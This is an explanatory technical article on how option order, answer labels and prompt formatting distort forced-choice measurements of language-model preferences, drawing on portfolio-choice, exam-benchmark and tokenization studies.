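# Option order, position and formatting biases in measuring language-model choices

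## Forced-choice measurement and the artifacts that can enter it

Forced-choice measurement tests what a language model favours by giving it a prompt that lists two or more options, requiring it to pick one, and recording the pick. The picks from many such prompts are evidence of which outcomes the model ranks above others, how strongly, and whether the ranking is consistent. "Preference" here describes behaviour. For example, in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) use the word to mean that a model's choices look as if an ordering of the items had produced them, and make no claim about what happens inside the model.

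A model's choices also depend on things unrelated to what the options say. The same model may answer differently when the prompt reverses the order of the options, labels them with different letters or separates them with different punctuation. Tracing one question from the prompt to the recorded choice shows where these effects can enter.

### From prompt to recorded choice

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios. In their example question, portfolio A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (how widely returns vary around their average) of 10%. For portfolio B, the figures are 12% and 20%. The model must say which portfolio it prefers, answering only A or B, and the prompt ends with "I choose Option". B earns more on average but carries more risk, so the choice depends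 on how much the chooser minds risk, and there is no correct answer.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the prompt, it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

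Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Suppose that "A" has a logit of 20, "B" has a logit of 21 and all other tokens have negligible probability. At temperature 1, the model answers B with probability 73%. The log-odds of B against A, ln(0.73/0.27), equal the gap between the two logits, which is 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles this gap and raises the probability of B to 88%, while raising the temperature to 2 lowers the probability to 62%. Close to zero, the model answers B every time. A low temperature therefore makes a model's preference look stronger without changing which option it ranks higher.

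Log-odds are the natural unit here because percentages make an effect look smaller when a choice is already close to 0% or 100%. Adding one unit of log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises 99.3% only to 99.8%.

With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, a researcher can read the logits directly from a single pass through the model. Most closed models return only the sampled answer, so Buchanan and Foster estimated the probabilities for OpenAI and Anthropic models from 20 to 50 repeated queries per question. Researchers also can't fully control the sampling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes hosted models whose answers vary even at temperature 0, where a model should repeat itself exactly. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's explanation that a server processes requests in batches whose size changes with the load. Some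 recent models have no temperature setting. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, lists the setting as ignored for Claude Opus 4.7, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* gives the same change for Claude Sonnet 5.

Researchers still have to turn the model's output into a recorded A or B. They can compare the probabilities of the two letters as the first token of the reply, or let the model write its reply and look for the choice in the text. *Look at the Text* (2024) traces the first method to older models, some of which could only assign probabilities to the given answers, while others followed instructions too poorly for their text to be interpretable. Chat models may open with "Sure" or refuse to answer, and then the first token can point to a different option from the text. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on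 opinion questions and found that they disagreed in 66% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and in 13% for the largest. Those models are old, but every study still has to choose a method. Models that reason at length before answering complicate this because they give their choice only at the end. Chawla and colleagues took the letter that followed the reasoning and discarded any output that named neither option.

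### From many choices to a claim about goals

A single answer of B is weak evidence of a model's attitude to risk. Researchers first need to establish that the model gives the same answer on most repeats of the same prompt, and then that its answers agree across rewordings, which is harder to achieve. Buchanan and Foster fitted a number β to each model's choices, which is zero if the model ignores risk and higher the more it avoids risk. For Gemma 4 31B, β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 under three versions of the prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.0091 under the main version, 0.0058 under a more neutral wording and 0.0002 under a compact layout. A researcher who had used only the compact version would have concluded that Llama 3.1 8B was almost indifferent to risk.

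Preferences over several options should also be transitive: a model that prefers x to y and y to z should prefer x to z. If it prefers z to x instead, the three choices form a cycle. A model with cyclic preferences can lose money for anyone it trades for, because a counterparty can charge a little for each exchange around the cycle. Cycles also arise by chance in a quarter of all triples when each choice is a fair coin flip, so a measured cycle rate should be compared with that baseline. Strong stochastic transitivity is a stricter condition for choices expressed as probabilities. If a model picks x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, the condition requires it to pick x over z at least 80% of the time.

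The most ambitious claim is that a single utility scale, which assigns one number to each option, accounts for all the choices. In the portfolio study, that number is V = μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return and σ is the standard deviation, both in percent. At temperature 1, the log-odds of choosing B over A are κ(V_B − V_A), where κ measures how sharply the model responds to differences in utility. For the example question, V_B − V_A is 7 − 419β. The fitted values for Gemma 4 31B (β = 0.0045, κ = 1.48) give log-odds of about 7.6, so the model should almost always choose B. Those for Llama 3.1 8B (β = 0.0091, κ = 0.039) give 0.12, or B in 53% of cases. Both models favour B, so recording only each model's preferred option would hide this difference. But a small bias from option order could reverse Llama's choice without changing Gemma's.

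When the options have no numerical attributes, researchers fit a separate utility to each option and check the fit on choices held out of the fitting. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this kind of evidence in *Utility Engineering* to conclude that language models have coherent value systems. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that, for seven models choosing among religions, animals, countries and policies, one ranking per model and domain predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average and never fewer than 88.9%.

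Chawla and colleagues found less consistent choices in seven open-weight models. They measured how far the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity and compared this with simulated choices generated from only a single ranking and independent noise. For nearly every combination of model and task, the real violations were larger than the simulation could account for. When GPT-OSS 20B had to decide whom a self-driving car should sacrifice, it chose the male athlete over the male executive and the executive over the old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete. The researchers favour the explanation that a model mixes several rankings, each consistent in itself.

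The two results are compatible. Held-out accuracy measures how many choices a single ranking predicts correctly, and it predicts most of them when the items are widely spaced. The transitivity test checks whether the remaining errors are larger than noise can explain, and with enough repeats even small errors are. The failure of a single ranking also does not prove that there are several rankings, since social choice theory describes other ways a cycle can arise, such as comparisons along more than one dimension.

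Much of the interest in these scores comes from arguments about risk. The classic worry about misaligned AI is that a system will competently pursue a wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hot Mess of AI* that this worry assumes consistency. They split the errors of several models into a steady part and a part that varies from run to run, and found that the varying part makes up a larger share when models reason for longer. They therefore expect failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a hidden aim. Their tasks have target answers, but preference questions don't, so evidence about preferences has to come from agreement among the choices. If that agreement reflects the layout of the list, it isn't evidence about the model's goals either way.

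### Content, position, label and format

Whether a model picks an option can depend on the option's content, position and label, and on the prompt's format. Content is what the option says, position is its place in the list, and the label is the symbol attached to it. Format is the prompt's layout, including separators, spaces, line breaks, capitals and brackets. In the portfolio question, a researcher can change the position, label or format separately while keeping the content the same.

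| Variant | First line | Second line | Change from variant 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: expected return 5%, standard deviation 10% | B: expected return 12%, standard deviation 20% | none |
| 2 | B: expected return 12%, standard deviation 20% | A: expected return 5%, standard deviation 10% | position |
| 3 | B: expected return 5%, standard deviation 10% | A: expected return 12%, standard deviation 20% | label |
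| 4 | (A) Expected Return 5%; Standard Deviation 10% | (B) Expected Return 12%; Standard Deviation 20% | format |

Most studies swap the two options but keep the label A on the first line. Each option then has both a new position and a new label, so either could explain a change in the model's choice.

As a working test, an effect on choices counts as an artifact if the change that caused it gives a competent reader no reason to choose differently. Variants 2 to 4 meet this test, because an investor who wants the riskier portfolio in variant 1 has the same reason to want it in the others. Raising one of the returns to 14% does not meet it. Rewordings need more care than they usually get. For example, half of the prompts that Chawla and colleagues used for comparing jokes cast the model as a professional comedian, and a comedian may reasonably find a different joke funnier.

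Order can also be a borderline case. Suppose a prompt asks how to send out meeting notes and lists "to everyone who attended" first and "to the project lead only" second. Forms and settings menus often put the standard choice first, so a reader with no strong view may take the first option as the default and choose it. For that reader the order carries information, and a changed answer after a swap is not clearly an artifact. The researcher can remove most of this doubt by stating in the prompt that the order is random. If the effect remains, it is unlikely to come from readers taking the first option as the default.

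### Noise and bias

Some of the variation in a model's answers is random and shrinks with repetition. If a model answers B with probability 0.73, the measured share of B answers is typically off by about 10 percentage points after 20 repeats and by about 1 point after 2,000. Variation from server load should average out too, as long as the researcher interleaves the option orders over time instead of running all prompts of one order during busy hours.

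Repeating a question does not remove a bias that pushes every answer in the same direction. Buchanan and Foster isolated one such bias by pairing each portfolio with itself, so that the two options differed only in position and label. Their index for this test is 1 when the two letters are equally probable and 0 when one letter has all the probability. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.84, roughly a 58 to 42 split. GPT-4o scored 0.009 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet 0.000, which means that they gave the same letter almost every time, so twenty repeats would agree with each other but contain no information about preferences.

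Buchanan and Foster's appendix shows that this bias also affects choices between different portfolios, although their main text treats it as harmless on the ground that it appears only when the portfolios are identical. Where one portfolio was better on both return and risk, none of 1,260 comparisons across the seven open-weight models depended on position. Where higher return came with higher risk, the models chose the same list position under both orders in 14% of comparisons, and the share rose to 42% for portfolios of about equal fitted utility. Studies of preferences consist largely of questions without an obviously better option, which are the questions this bias affects.

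Randomizing a feature helps only if it is redrawn often enough. Chawla and colleagues replaced A and B with random letters, but their published algorithm draws the two letters once for each pair and keeps them through every prompt, both orders and all repeats. If a model tends to choose one of those letters, that bias always favors the same item and may look like structure in the preferences in a transitivity test. It is unclear how much this contributed to the violations they found. Buchanan and Foster saw no meaningful difference with randomly selected labels, but they used a different task and mostly different models.

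Artifacts can lower or raise a consistency score. A model with stable but weak preferences looks inconsistent when the order of the options sometimes overrides them. If each pair appears in only one randomly chosen order, the model's choices can form cycles even though its underlying ranking has none. Never varying the order can raise the score instead, because a model that always picks the first option will make the same choices every time. If every pair is also listed alphabetically, those choices contain no cycles and fit a single utility scale perfectly, but the scale only reproduces alphabetical order.

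## Position and label biases, and how to tell them apart

The usual test swaps the options but keeps the label A on the first line. This measures the size of an order effect, but it doesn't show whether the model prefers the first position or the letter A. The remedy depends on which it is, because new labels don't correct a preference for the first position.

### What a plain swap can recover

In the portfolio question, let δ_pos be the log-odds that an option gains from standing first, and δ_lab the log-odds that it gains from carrying the label A. If both simply add to the preference strength Δ, the log-odds of choosing the riskier portfolio are

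log-odds = Δ ± δ_pos ± δ_lab

The term δ_pos is added when the riskier portfolio is listed first and subtracted when it is listed second. The term δ_lab is added when that portfolio is labeled A and subtracted when it is labeled B. A plain swap covers only two of the four combinations, first with label A and second with label B. The average of the two results is Δ, and half their difference is δ_pos + δ_lab, which is the position term δ. The swap therefore recovers the preference correctly, but it can't determine how much of δ comes from position and how much from the label.

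A model with Δ = 0.5, δ_pos = 0.9 and δ_lab = −0.5 mildly prefers the riskier portfolio, and leans towards the option listed first and away from the one labelled A. The table gives its log-odds of choosing the riskier portfolio, with the probability in brackets.

| Riskier portfolio | Label A | Label B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 (71%) | 1.9 (87%) |
| Second | −0.9 (29%) | 0.1 (52%) |

The plain swap compares 0.9 with 0.1. It gives the right preference, 0.5, and a position term of only 0.4, so the model favours the riskier portfolio in both orders. The position term is this small only because two larger biases partly cancel. If the researcher replaced A and B with symbols that the model favours equally, the position term would rise to 0.9 and the model's choice would change with the order.

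Varying only position or only labels isolates one bias but distorts the estimate of the preference. If the labels travel with their content, so that the riskier portfolio is B in both orders, the results are 1.9 and 0.1. Half the difference is 0.9, which equals δ_pos, but the average is 1.0, twice the true preference, because the riskier portfolio always has the favoured label. If the riskier portfolio stays second and only the labels are swapped, the results are 0.1 and −0.9. Half the difference is the label bias, 0.5 in favour of B, but the average of −0.4 wrongly suggests that the model prefers the safer portfolio.

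The four cells together give all three quantities. Δ is the overall average, δ_pos is half the difference between the row averages (1.4 and −0.4), and δ_lab is half the difference between the column averages (0 and 1). With four results and only three unknowns, we can also check whether the effects simply add. If they do, the two prompts with labels in the order A, B should give the same average preference as the two with labels in the order B, A. If these averages differ, the unusual labelling has changed the preference itself.

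With four options, crossing every order with every assignment of labels takes 24 × 24 = 576 prompts per question, so researchers usually run only some of them. They can shuffle the labels down the list, for example B, D, A, C, so that any remaining tendency to choose one letter must be label bias. They can also remove the labels and ask for the option's text, which leaves only position bias. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) proposes a variant of this that replaces the usual letters with uniform, unordered labels and has the model answer with the whole option.

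Another approach is to remove the content. Nowak and colleagues used nonsense questions to expose a model's biases, and Jeong et al. (2025) estimated position preferences from many meaningless prompts. These tests show what a model does when the content gives it no reason to prefer an option, which can be a poor guide to how it answers real questions. In the portfolio study by Buchanan and Foster, Gemma 4 31B put nearly all its probability on one letter when the two portfolios were identical. Yet when higher return came with higher risk, it chose the same position in both orders in only 4% of comparisons, the lowest rate of seven models. Llama 3.1 8B split its probability almost evenly between identical portfolios, but chose the same position in both orders in 14% of the trade-offs.

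### The case for label bias in 2023

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, showed that models change their answers when the options are reordered. They suspected that this happens when a model is unsure between its top two or three options and position affects which one it picks.

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked whether the bias came from an option's position or its letter. They tested 20 models on three benchmarks, including MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions from 57 subjects. Moving every correct answer to A raised Llama 30B's accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest with the correct answers at C (74.2%) and lowest with them at D (60.9%).

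To find the cause, they shuffled the labels in one test and removed them in another. They first calculated the recall for each label, which is how often the model is right when the correct answer carries that label. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of these recalls, in percentage points, so a model without bias would score near zero. ARC is a benchmark of science questions.

| GPT-3.5 Turbo | MMLU spread | MMLU accuracy | ARC spread | ARC accuracy |
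|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels in order | 5.5 | 67.2% | 3.3 | 84.3% |
| Labels shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9% | 3.7 | 80.3% |
| Labels removed | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.6 | 84.9% |

When the labels are shuffled, every letter can appear in every place, so position bias averages out of the comparison between letters, but the spread barely changed. When the labels are removed, only position bias can remain, and there was little of it. Zheng and colleagues concluded that label bias was a main cause, and proposed a correction that estimates a model's prior preference for each label and removes it.

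Both tests also change something else. Accuracy fell by three to four points when the letters were shuffled, which suggests that shuffling makes a question harder to answer. Without labels, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write out the whole option, and this change in how it answered may account for some of the drop in the spread.

Position bias varied irregularly across models. With the labels removed, it was marginal in Llama 13B but still pronounced in Llama 30B and Falcon 40B. In Llama 2 70B, removing the labels slightly increased the spread on MMLU and ARC, as would be expected if label and position bias had been offsetting each other.

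### Where current models stand

Newer models show smaller effects on average, with some large exceptions. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, from Qwen3 1.7B to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, on MMLU with the correct answer in each of the four positions. The labels stayed in alphabetical order, so the results mix position and label bias. When the models answered directly, the gap between the best and worst positions ranged from 1.6 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 15.3 for Qwen3 1.7B. The paper concludes that larger models are less biased, but there are exceptions, such as Qwen3 235B, which had a gap of 12.1 points compared with 6.6 for Qwen3 8B. Results in English also don't carry over to other languages. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

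Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, measured position preferences more directly. The study took 400 four-option questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges and showed three models only the options, without the question. It put the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. If a model picks positions without reading the options, its accuracy when the correct option is in a given position equals the rate at which it picks that position. The four accuracies must therefore add up to 1, however strong the preference. A higher sum means the model recognises some correct options from their wording alone.

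| Model | Gap between best and worst place | Sum of the four accuracies | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 18 points | 1.09 | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 points | 1.43 | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 points | 2.01 | 50% |

Sonnet 4.6 picked the last option 45% of the time and the first 8%. Its accuracy was 12% when the correct answer came first and 65% when it came last. GPT-5.6 picked all four positions about equally often. The size of a model's position bias therefore has no fixed relation to how much it uses the options' content.

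Ovcharov also replaced the Latin letters with Cyrillic letters and with digits. Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option in 9% to 10% of cases with all three label sets, but chose the last option in 31% to 48%, depending on the set. He interprets this as mainly a position bias with a smaller label effect, the reverse of what Zheng and colleagues found in older models. His test is weaker than theirs on this point because the labels always stayed in their usual order. The first option was always A, the Cyrillic А or 1, so a model that avoids the first label in a sequence would produce the same results, and only shuffling the labels could rule that out. The models also never saw the question, so the effect sizes describe guessing under extreme uncertainty, not ordinary use.

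In an October 2026 test reported in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,700 visible graduate-level and legal questions with the options in eight orders: the original, its reverse and six random ones. Each option kept its label, so a changed choice cannot come from an option receiving a new letter. They also ran every question eight times in its original order, which shows how often a model changes its answer when the order stays the same.

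The comparison covered six general-purpose models at low reasoning effort: Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1-sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash. In all six, the share of questions on which the model changed its choice at least once was only 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points higher across eight different orders than across eight repeats of the same order. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, for example, changed its choice on 46.3% of questions when the order stayed the same and on 51.1% when it varied. Most of the apparent sensitivity to order in these models is therefore noise. The comparison probably understates position bias somewhat, because a question on which the choice already changes under repetition can't add to the difference when order affects it too.

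The results were quite different for Jev, a commercial model that returns a choice from the listed options through a decision interface instead of writing out an answer. In both versions tested, the share of changed choices was about 26 percentage points higher when the options were reordered than when the question was simply repeated. Twelve models built to imitate Jev gave the same answer in all eight repeats on 92% to 100% of questions, but reordering raised their share of changed choices by 36 to 69 points. They would have ranked as the most reliable models in the study if only repetition had been tested.

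Reversing the options can change many of a model's answers with little effect on its accuracy. When Song and colleagues reversed them, GPT-6.1-sol changed its choice on a tenth of the questions. It lost 56 correct answers, gained 62 and switched between wrong answers on another 52 questions, so its accuracy rose by only about a third of a percentage point.

The difficulty of a benchmark also affects whether position bias can be detected. Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, ran GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 on five MMLU subjects, trying every order of the options in a total of 24,000 calls. If each call tested one of the 24 orders, there were 50 questions per model and subject. The statistical test detected position bias only where a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Near 100%, a model answers almost every question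 correctly in every order, which leaves too little variation for the test to detect. The most capable models score above this range on ordinary MMLU questions, so a null result there doesn't show that they are unbiased.

The lower limit seems less general, since Sonnet 4.6 averaged 36% on Ovcharov's hidden questions and still had a 53-point accuracy gap between positions. Ovcharov measured accuracy separately for each position, whereas Tamba attributes the missing signal at low accuracy to the load of processing the questions, which he says hides differences between subjects. Preference questions have no correct answers and so no accuracy ceiling, but an obviously better option will similarly hide a model's position bias.

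Studies that use models to judge which of two texts is better disagree about how much position bias remains. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that position bias "has almost disappeared" from judges of 2026. Five of them scored at most 6 on its measure, while older judges scored 37 and 21. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between an original research proposal and a version with a planted flaw, and often picked the original in one order but not in the other. Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the most visible effects, even though its explanation named the flaw in 92% of the cases where it chose correctly. The studies may disagree because a proposal and its tampered copy are harder to tell apart than two ordinary answers.

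### Why close options are more exposed

The formula for the plain swap shows why it matters how close the options are. With a position term δ, the log-odds of choosing an option are Δ + δ when it is first and Δ − δ when it is second. The favoured option changes with the order only if δ is larger than Δ in absolute value. For δ = 0.7, a model with Δ = 3 chooses its preferred option with probability 98% when it is first and 91% when it is second. With Δ = 1, the probabilities are 85% and 57%. With Δ = 0.1, they are 69% and 35%, so the model favours whichever option is first.

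The portfolio choices that Buchanan and Foster recorded fit this account, with position deciding more of them as preferences weakened. When one portfolio was obviously better, the average preference strength was 6.1 in log-odds and position decided none of the choices. The average strength fell to 4.2 for trade-offs and to 1.8 for portfolios of about equal fitted utility, where position decided 42% of choices. In that last group, the share ranged from 27% for Gemma 2 9B to 59% for Llama 3.1 70B.

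In several of these models the position term varies with the questions, although a constant term would be enough to produce this pattern. Buchanan and Foster sorted their questions into three groups by how difficult the choice should be. The average position term differed between the groups by 0.9 in Gemma 2 9B, but by only 0.07 in Llama 3.1 70B. In Qwen 3 8B, even the sign changed. The model favoured the first option by 0.30 in the main sample of portfolios and the second option by 0.97 in a random sample from the same range. A model's measured position bias therefore depends on the set of questions as well as the model, and a correction estimated on one set can be wrong on another.

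Exam questions provide similar but less clear evidence. In the eight-order test, most models changed their choices more often on hard questions than on easy ones, with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as an exception. But those rates include ordinary noise, which may also be higher on hard questions, and the hard questions cover different subjects from the easy ones. The portfolio study has a stronger design because it compares each question with its mirror image and avoids sampling noise by reading the logits directly.

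### Whether reasoning reduces the effect

Reasoning before answering usually reduces bias on exam questions. Zheng and colleagues found only a small improvement in GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose spread on MMLU fell from 5.5 to 4.5. Li and colleagues tested newer models and found that adding "Let's think step by step" cut the gap from 12.1 to 2.7 points for Qwen3 235B and from 8.1 to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4. It made no difference for GPT-5.2, and the gap rose from 1.6 to 3.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Li and colleagues call models with a long reasoning phase almost immune to position bias, but on multiple-choice questions that claim rests on two DeepSeek models, one of which already had little bias.

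The portfolio study found the opposite. Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing, and the position term grew in all four. Part of this growth could be a change in scale, because models often give an answer a higher probability after writing an argument for it, which inflates all log-odds. Dividing the position term by κ, the sharpness of the model's response to utility, removes this effect and expresses the bias in units of utility.

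| Model | δ, direct | δ, with reasoning | δ/κ, direct | δ/κ, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.30 | −1.14 | 1.0 | −1.9 |

The bias still grows in every model after this adjustment, and in Qwen 3 8B it changes direction. These are small models prompted to reason, so the result may not hold for large models trained to reason. Training a model to reason doesn't guarantee balanced choices either. DeepSeek R1, which always reasons before it answers, chose the last option in 35% of Ovcharov's hidden questions and the first in 12%.

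An unsigned summary on the website NeuronFeed describes research in which position bias rose with the length of the reasoning. In the full DeepSeek-R1, the bias score was 0.019 overall and 0.071 for the longest quarter of answers. Models tend to reason longest about questions that are hard for them, so length may just be a sign of uncertainty. Option order can also influence the reasoning itself. In *Tampered ML*, several models reasoned for longer and reported less confidence when the original proposal came second.

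A plausible reading is that reasoning reduces the order effect when it leads to the same answer from either order, as a calculation does. A question about preferences may have no such answer, so the model may instead argue for the option it was already leaning towards. No study here tests this directly by giving the same large reasoning models both kinds of question, so researchers who use reasoning models to measure preferences can't yet assume that option order has no effect.

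### Direction and proposed causes

The direction of the bias varies by model. On Ovcharov's hidden questions, Llama 3.1 8B chose A in 92% of cases and Ministral 8B in 2%, while Pixtral Large favoured B and Sonnet 4.6 favoured D. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) found earlier that Claude Opus strongly preferred the last answer and Llama 3 8B the first. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no position preference with two answers but shifted towards the last as more were added. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), judges chose from a five-point scale, with each score listed equally often in each position, and the direction of the bias again depended on the judge.

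One proposed cause is the training data. If C is the correct answer more often than A in the texts a model learns from, the model may favour C. Zheng and colleagues found little support for this, because models of different sizes trained on the same data showed no common pattern. They suspected that the data, its order in training, model size and training settings interact, but did not test this.

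There is better evidence that examples in the prompt can shift the bias. When the prompt included five worked examples and models answered directly, the gap in Li and colleagues' test rose from 15.3 to 56.9 points for Qwen3 1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. An obvious possible cause is an uneven spread of correct letters among the examples, but Li and colleagues did not vary that spread on its own. The same examples narrowed the gap in other models, including Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.2.

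Another explanation is the architecture. In most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it (causal attention), so the model processes the first option without access to the second, but the second with access to the first. Positional encoding, which tells the model where each token is, can also give nearby text more weight than distant text, and the last option is nearest to the answer. Both mechanisms could lead a model to treat positions differently, but they don't explain which position it favors. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B have very similar architectures, yet the smaller model chose A on 92% of Ovcharov's hidden questions and the larger one on 8%, so the difference must come from size or training.

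Changing a model's internal state is a more direct way to test for a cause. *One Bias After Another* (2026) does this with reward models, which score answers and are used to train other models. The researchers identified and removed directions in the activations that represent "the selected answer is at position A", and the equivalent directions for B, C and D. In a reward model based on DeBERTa, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points on arithmetic questions. In one based on Llama 8B, it stayed at about 7.6. Because each letter always appeared in the same position, removing the directions also removed the labels' contribution.

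DeBERTa does not use causal attention, which means every token can draw on the whole text. It still had the largest bias of the five models, so causal attention can't be necessary for a strong order effect.

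## Formatting, whitespace and the reading of answers

A prompt's layout can change which option the model chooses, or how the model words its reply, so that the researcher's software records the same choice differently. Many published figures on format sensitivity mix these two effects, and most of them measure accuracy on questions with a correct answer, not preferences.

### How a space changes the tokens

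Before a model processes a prompt, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so "A" with a leading space and "A" without one are separate tokens with separate logits. The table shows a constructed example based on the portfolio prompt, though the exact split differs between tokenizers. In the table, ␣ stands for a space, ↵ stands for a line break, and dots separate the tokens.

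| End of the prompt | Tokens | Token that continues it with answer A |
|---|---|---|
| No trailing space | I · ␣choose · ␣Option | ␣A |
| Trailing space | I · ␣choose · ␣Option · ␣ | A |
| Line break | I · ␣choose · ␣Option · ↵ | A |

In ordinary text, the tokenizer splits "Option A" into ␣Option and ␣A. The model has rarely encountered a lone space followed by a bare A in training, because the tokenizer normally joins the two. A prompt that ends in a space creates this rare situation. The model may then produce ␣A anyway, which results in two spaces, or produce something other than a letter. A researcher who compares the logits of ␣A and ␣B after a trailing space is also comparing the wrong tokens.

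Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, tested how much token boundaries matter by adding spaces, tabs and line breaks to the end of 164 programming prompts. They compared seven-billion-parameter models they had trained. One read tokens, and another read raw bytes, the units in which computers store characters, so it had no token boundaries to disturb. The table shows how many problems each model solved under seven of the nine versions of the prompts.

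| Added to the end of the prompt | Token-based model | Byte-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.15% | 27.44% |
| Line break | 3.05% | 26.83% |
| Space and line break | 0.61% | 26.83% |
| Two line breaks | 0.00% | 28.05% |
| Line break and three spaces | 33.54% | 27.44% |
| Line break and four spaces | 25.61% | 27.44% |
| Line break and tab | 34.15% | 25.61% |

These additions do not change what the prompt means, but adding a single line break reduced the token-based model's correct solutions by nine tenths. A third model, which was trained mostly on tokenized text but takes bytes as input when in use, stayed between 31% and 34% throughout. This suggests that the drop comes from how the prompt is encoded for the model, not from a lack of programming knowledge.

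The pattern also fits the explanation above. Python programmers usually indent the body of a function by four spaces, and a tokenizer that joins the last space to the next word leaves three spaces before that token. Three added spaces did better than four, although the difference was only 13 of the 164 problems.

The test covered code completion by fairly small models, not chat models choosing between options, and it did not test a trailing space by itself. Chat services usually add markers after the user's message, so a stray space at the end of the message doesn't come directly before the answer. The risk is greater with models trained only to continue text, and when the researcher supplies the first words of the reply.

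### Reported effects on accuracy

In a widely cited early study, Sclar and colleagues (2023) compared prompt formats that have the same meaning but differ in features such as separators, spacing and capitals. On some tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of text tasks with written instructions, the format changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Typical differences were smaller, and the models tested date from 2023 or earlier.

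Benchmark prompts often include a few worked examples before the real question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separates these examples. They tried 30 characters, including the comma, the hash sign and the line break. On MMLU, the gap between the best and the worst character was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. They could make any of the three models rank first by changing the character.

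Larger models were not less sensitive to the character separating the examples. On a benchmark of common-sense questions, the accuracy gap between separators was 29.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 40 points for the 70B version. GPT-4o had the largest gap on MMLU, 45.6 points, with 78.6% accuracy when "@" separated the examples and 33.0% when "?" did.

The gap between the best and worst format can exaggerate how unstable a model usually is. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% across the 30 characters with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so its result with "?" lies about four standard deviations below its average. That one character accounts for more than half of the total variance, and the model would have looked much steadier without it. Testing more formats can widen the gap but cannot narrow it, so gaps from studies with different numbers of formats are not comparable.

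This experiment has limited direct relevance to preference measurement, because many forced-choice prompts contain no worked examples. In prompts that do, Su and colleagues found that naming the separator between examples helps, raising Qwen 2.5 7B's MMLU accuracy by 14.2 points. When the prompt did not name the separator, the line break and the exclamation mark worked well.

A change in accuracy can mean that the model's answers changed or that the scoring software stopped recognizing them. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) measured both. Mehta gave four models 200 questions from each of seven benchmarks, with five sets of formatting instructions, and repeated every prompt five times, for a total of 140,000 replies. One set asked only for the final answer, one required JSON, two required lines of named fields (one with marked boundaries and one without), and one asked for reasoning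 followed by an answer.

The Format Sensitivity Index is the model's highest accuracy across the five formats minus its lowest. Mehta computed the same difference for the share of replies from which his software could extract an answer. Both are averages over the seven benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Range of accuracy | Range of readable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.763 | 0.969 |
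| Gemma 2 9B | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.024 | 0.003 |

Phi-4's results show how unreadable replies can produce the large values. When the prompt required JSON without extra markup, the model still opened 85.3% of its replies with a code fence, the row of symbols that marks a block of code. The software could read only 2.8% of the replies, and Mehta counted the rest as wrong, so accuracy was 0.7%. That figure is almost no evidence of what Phi-4 knew. Across all combinations of model, benchmark and format, a 10-point rise in readable replies was associated with a rise of about 8 points in accuracy, after adjusting for differences between models, benchmarks and formats.

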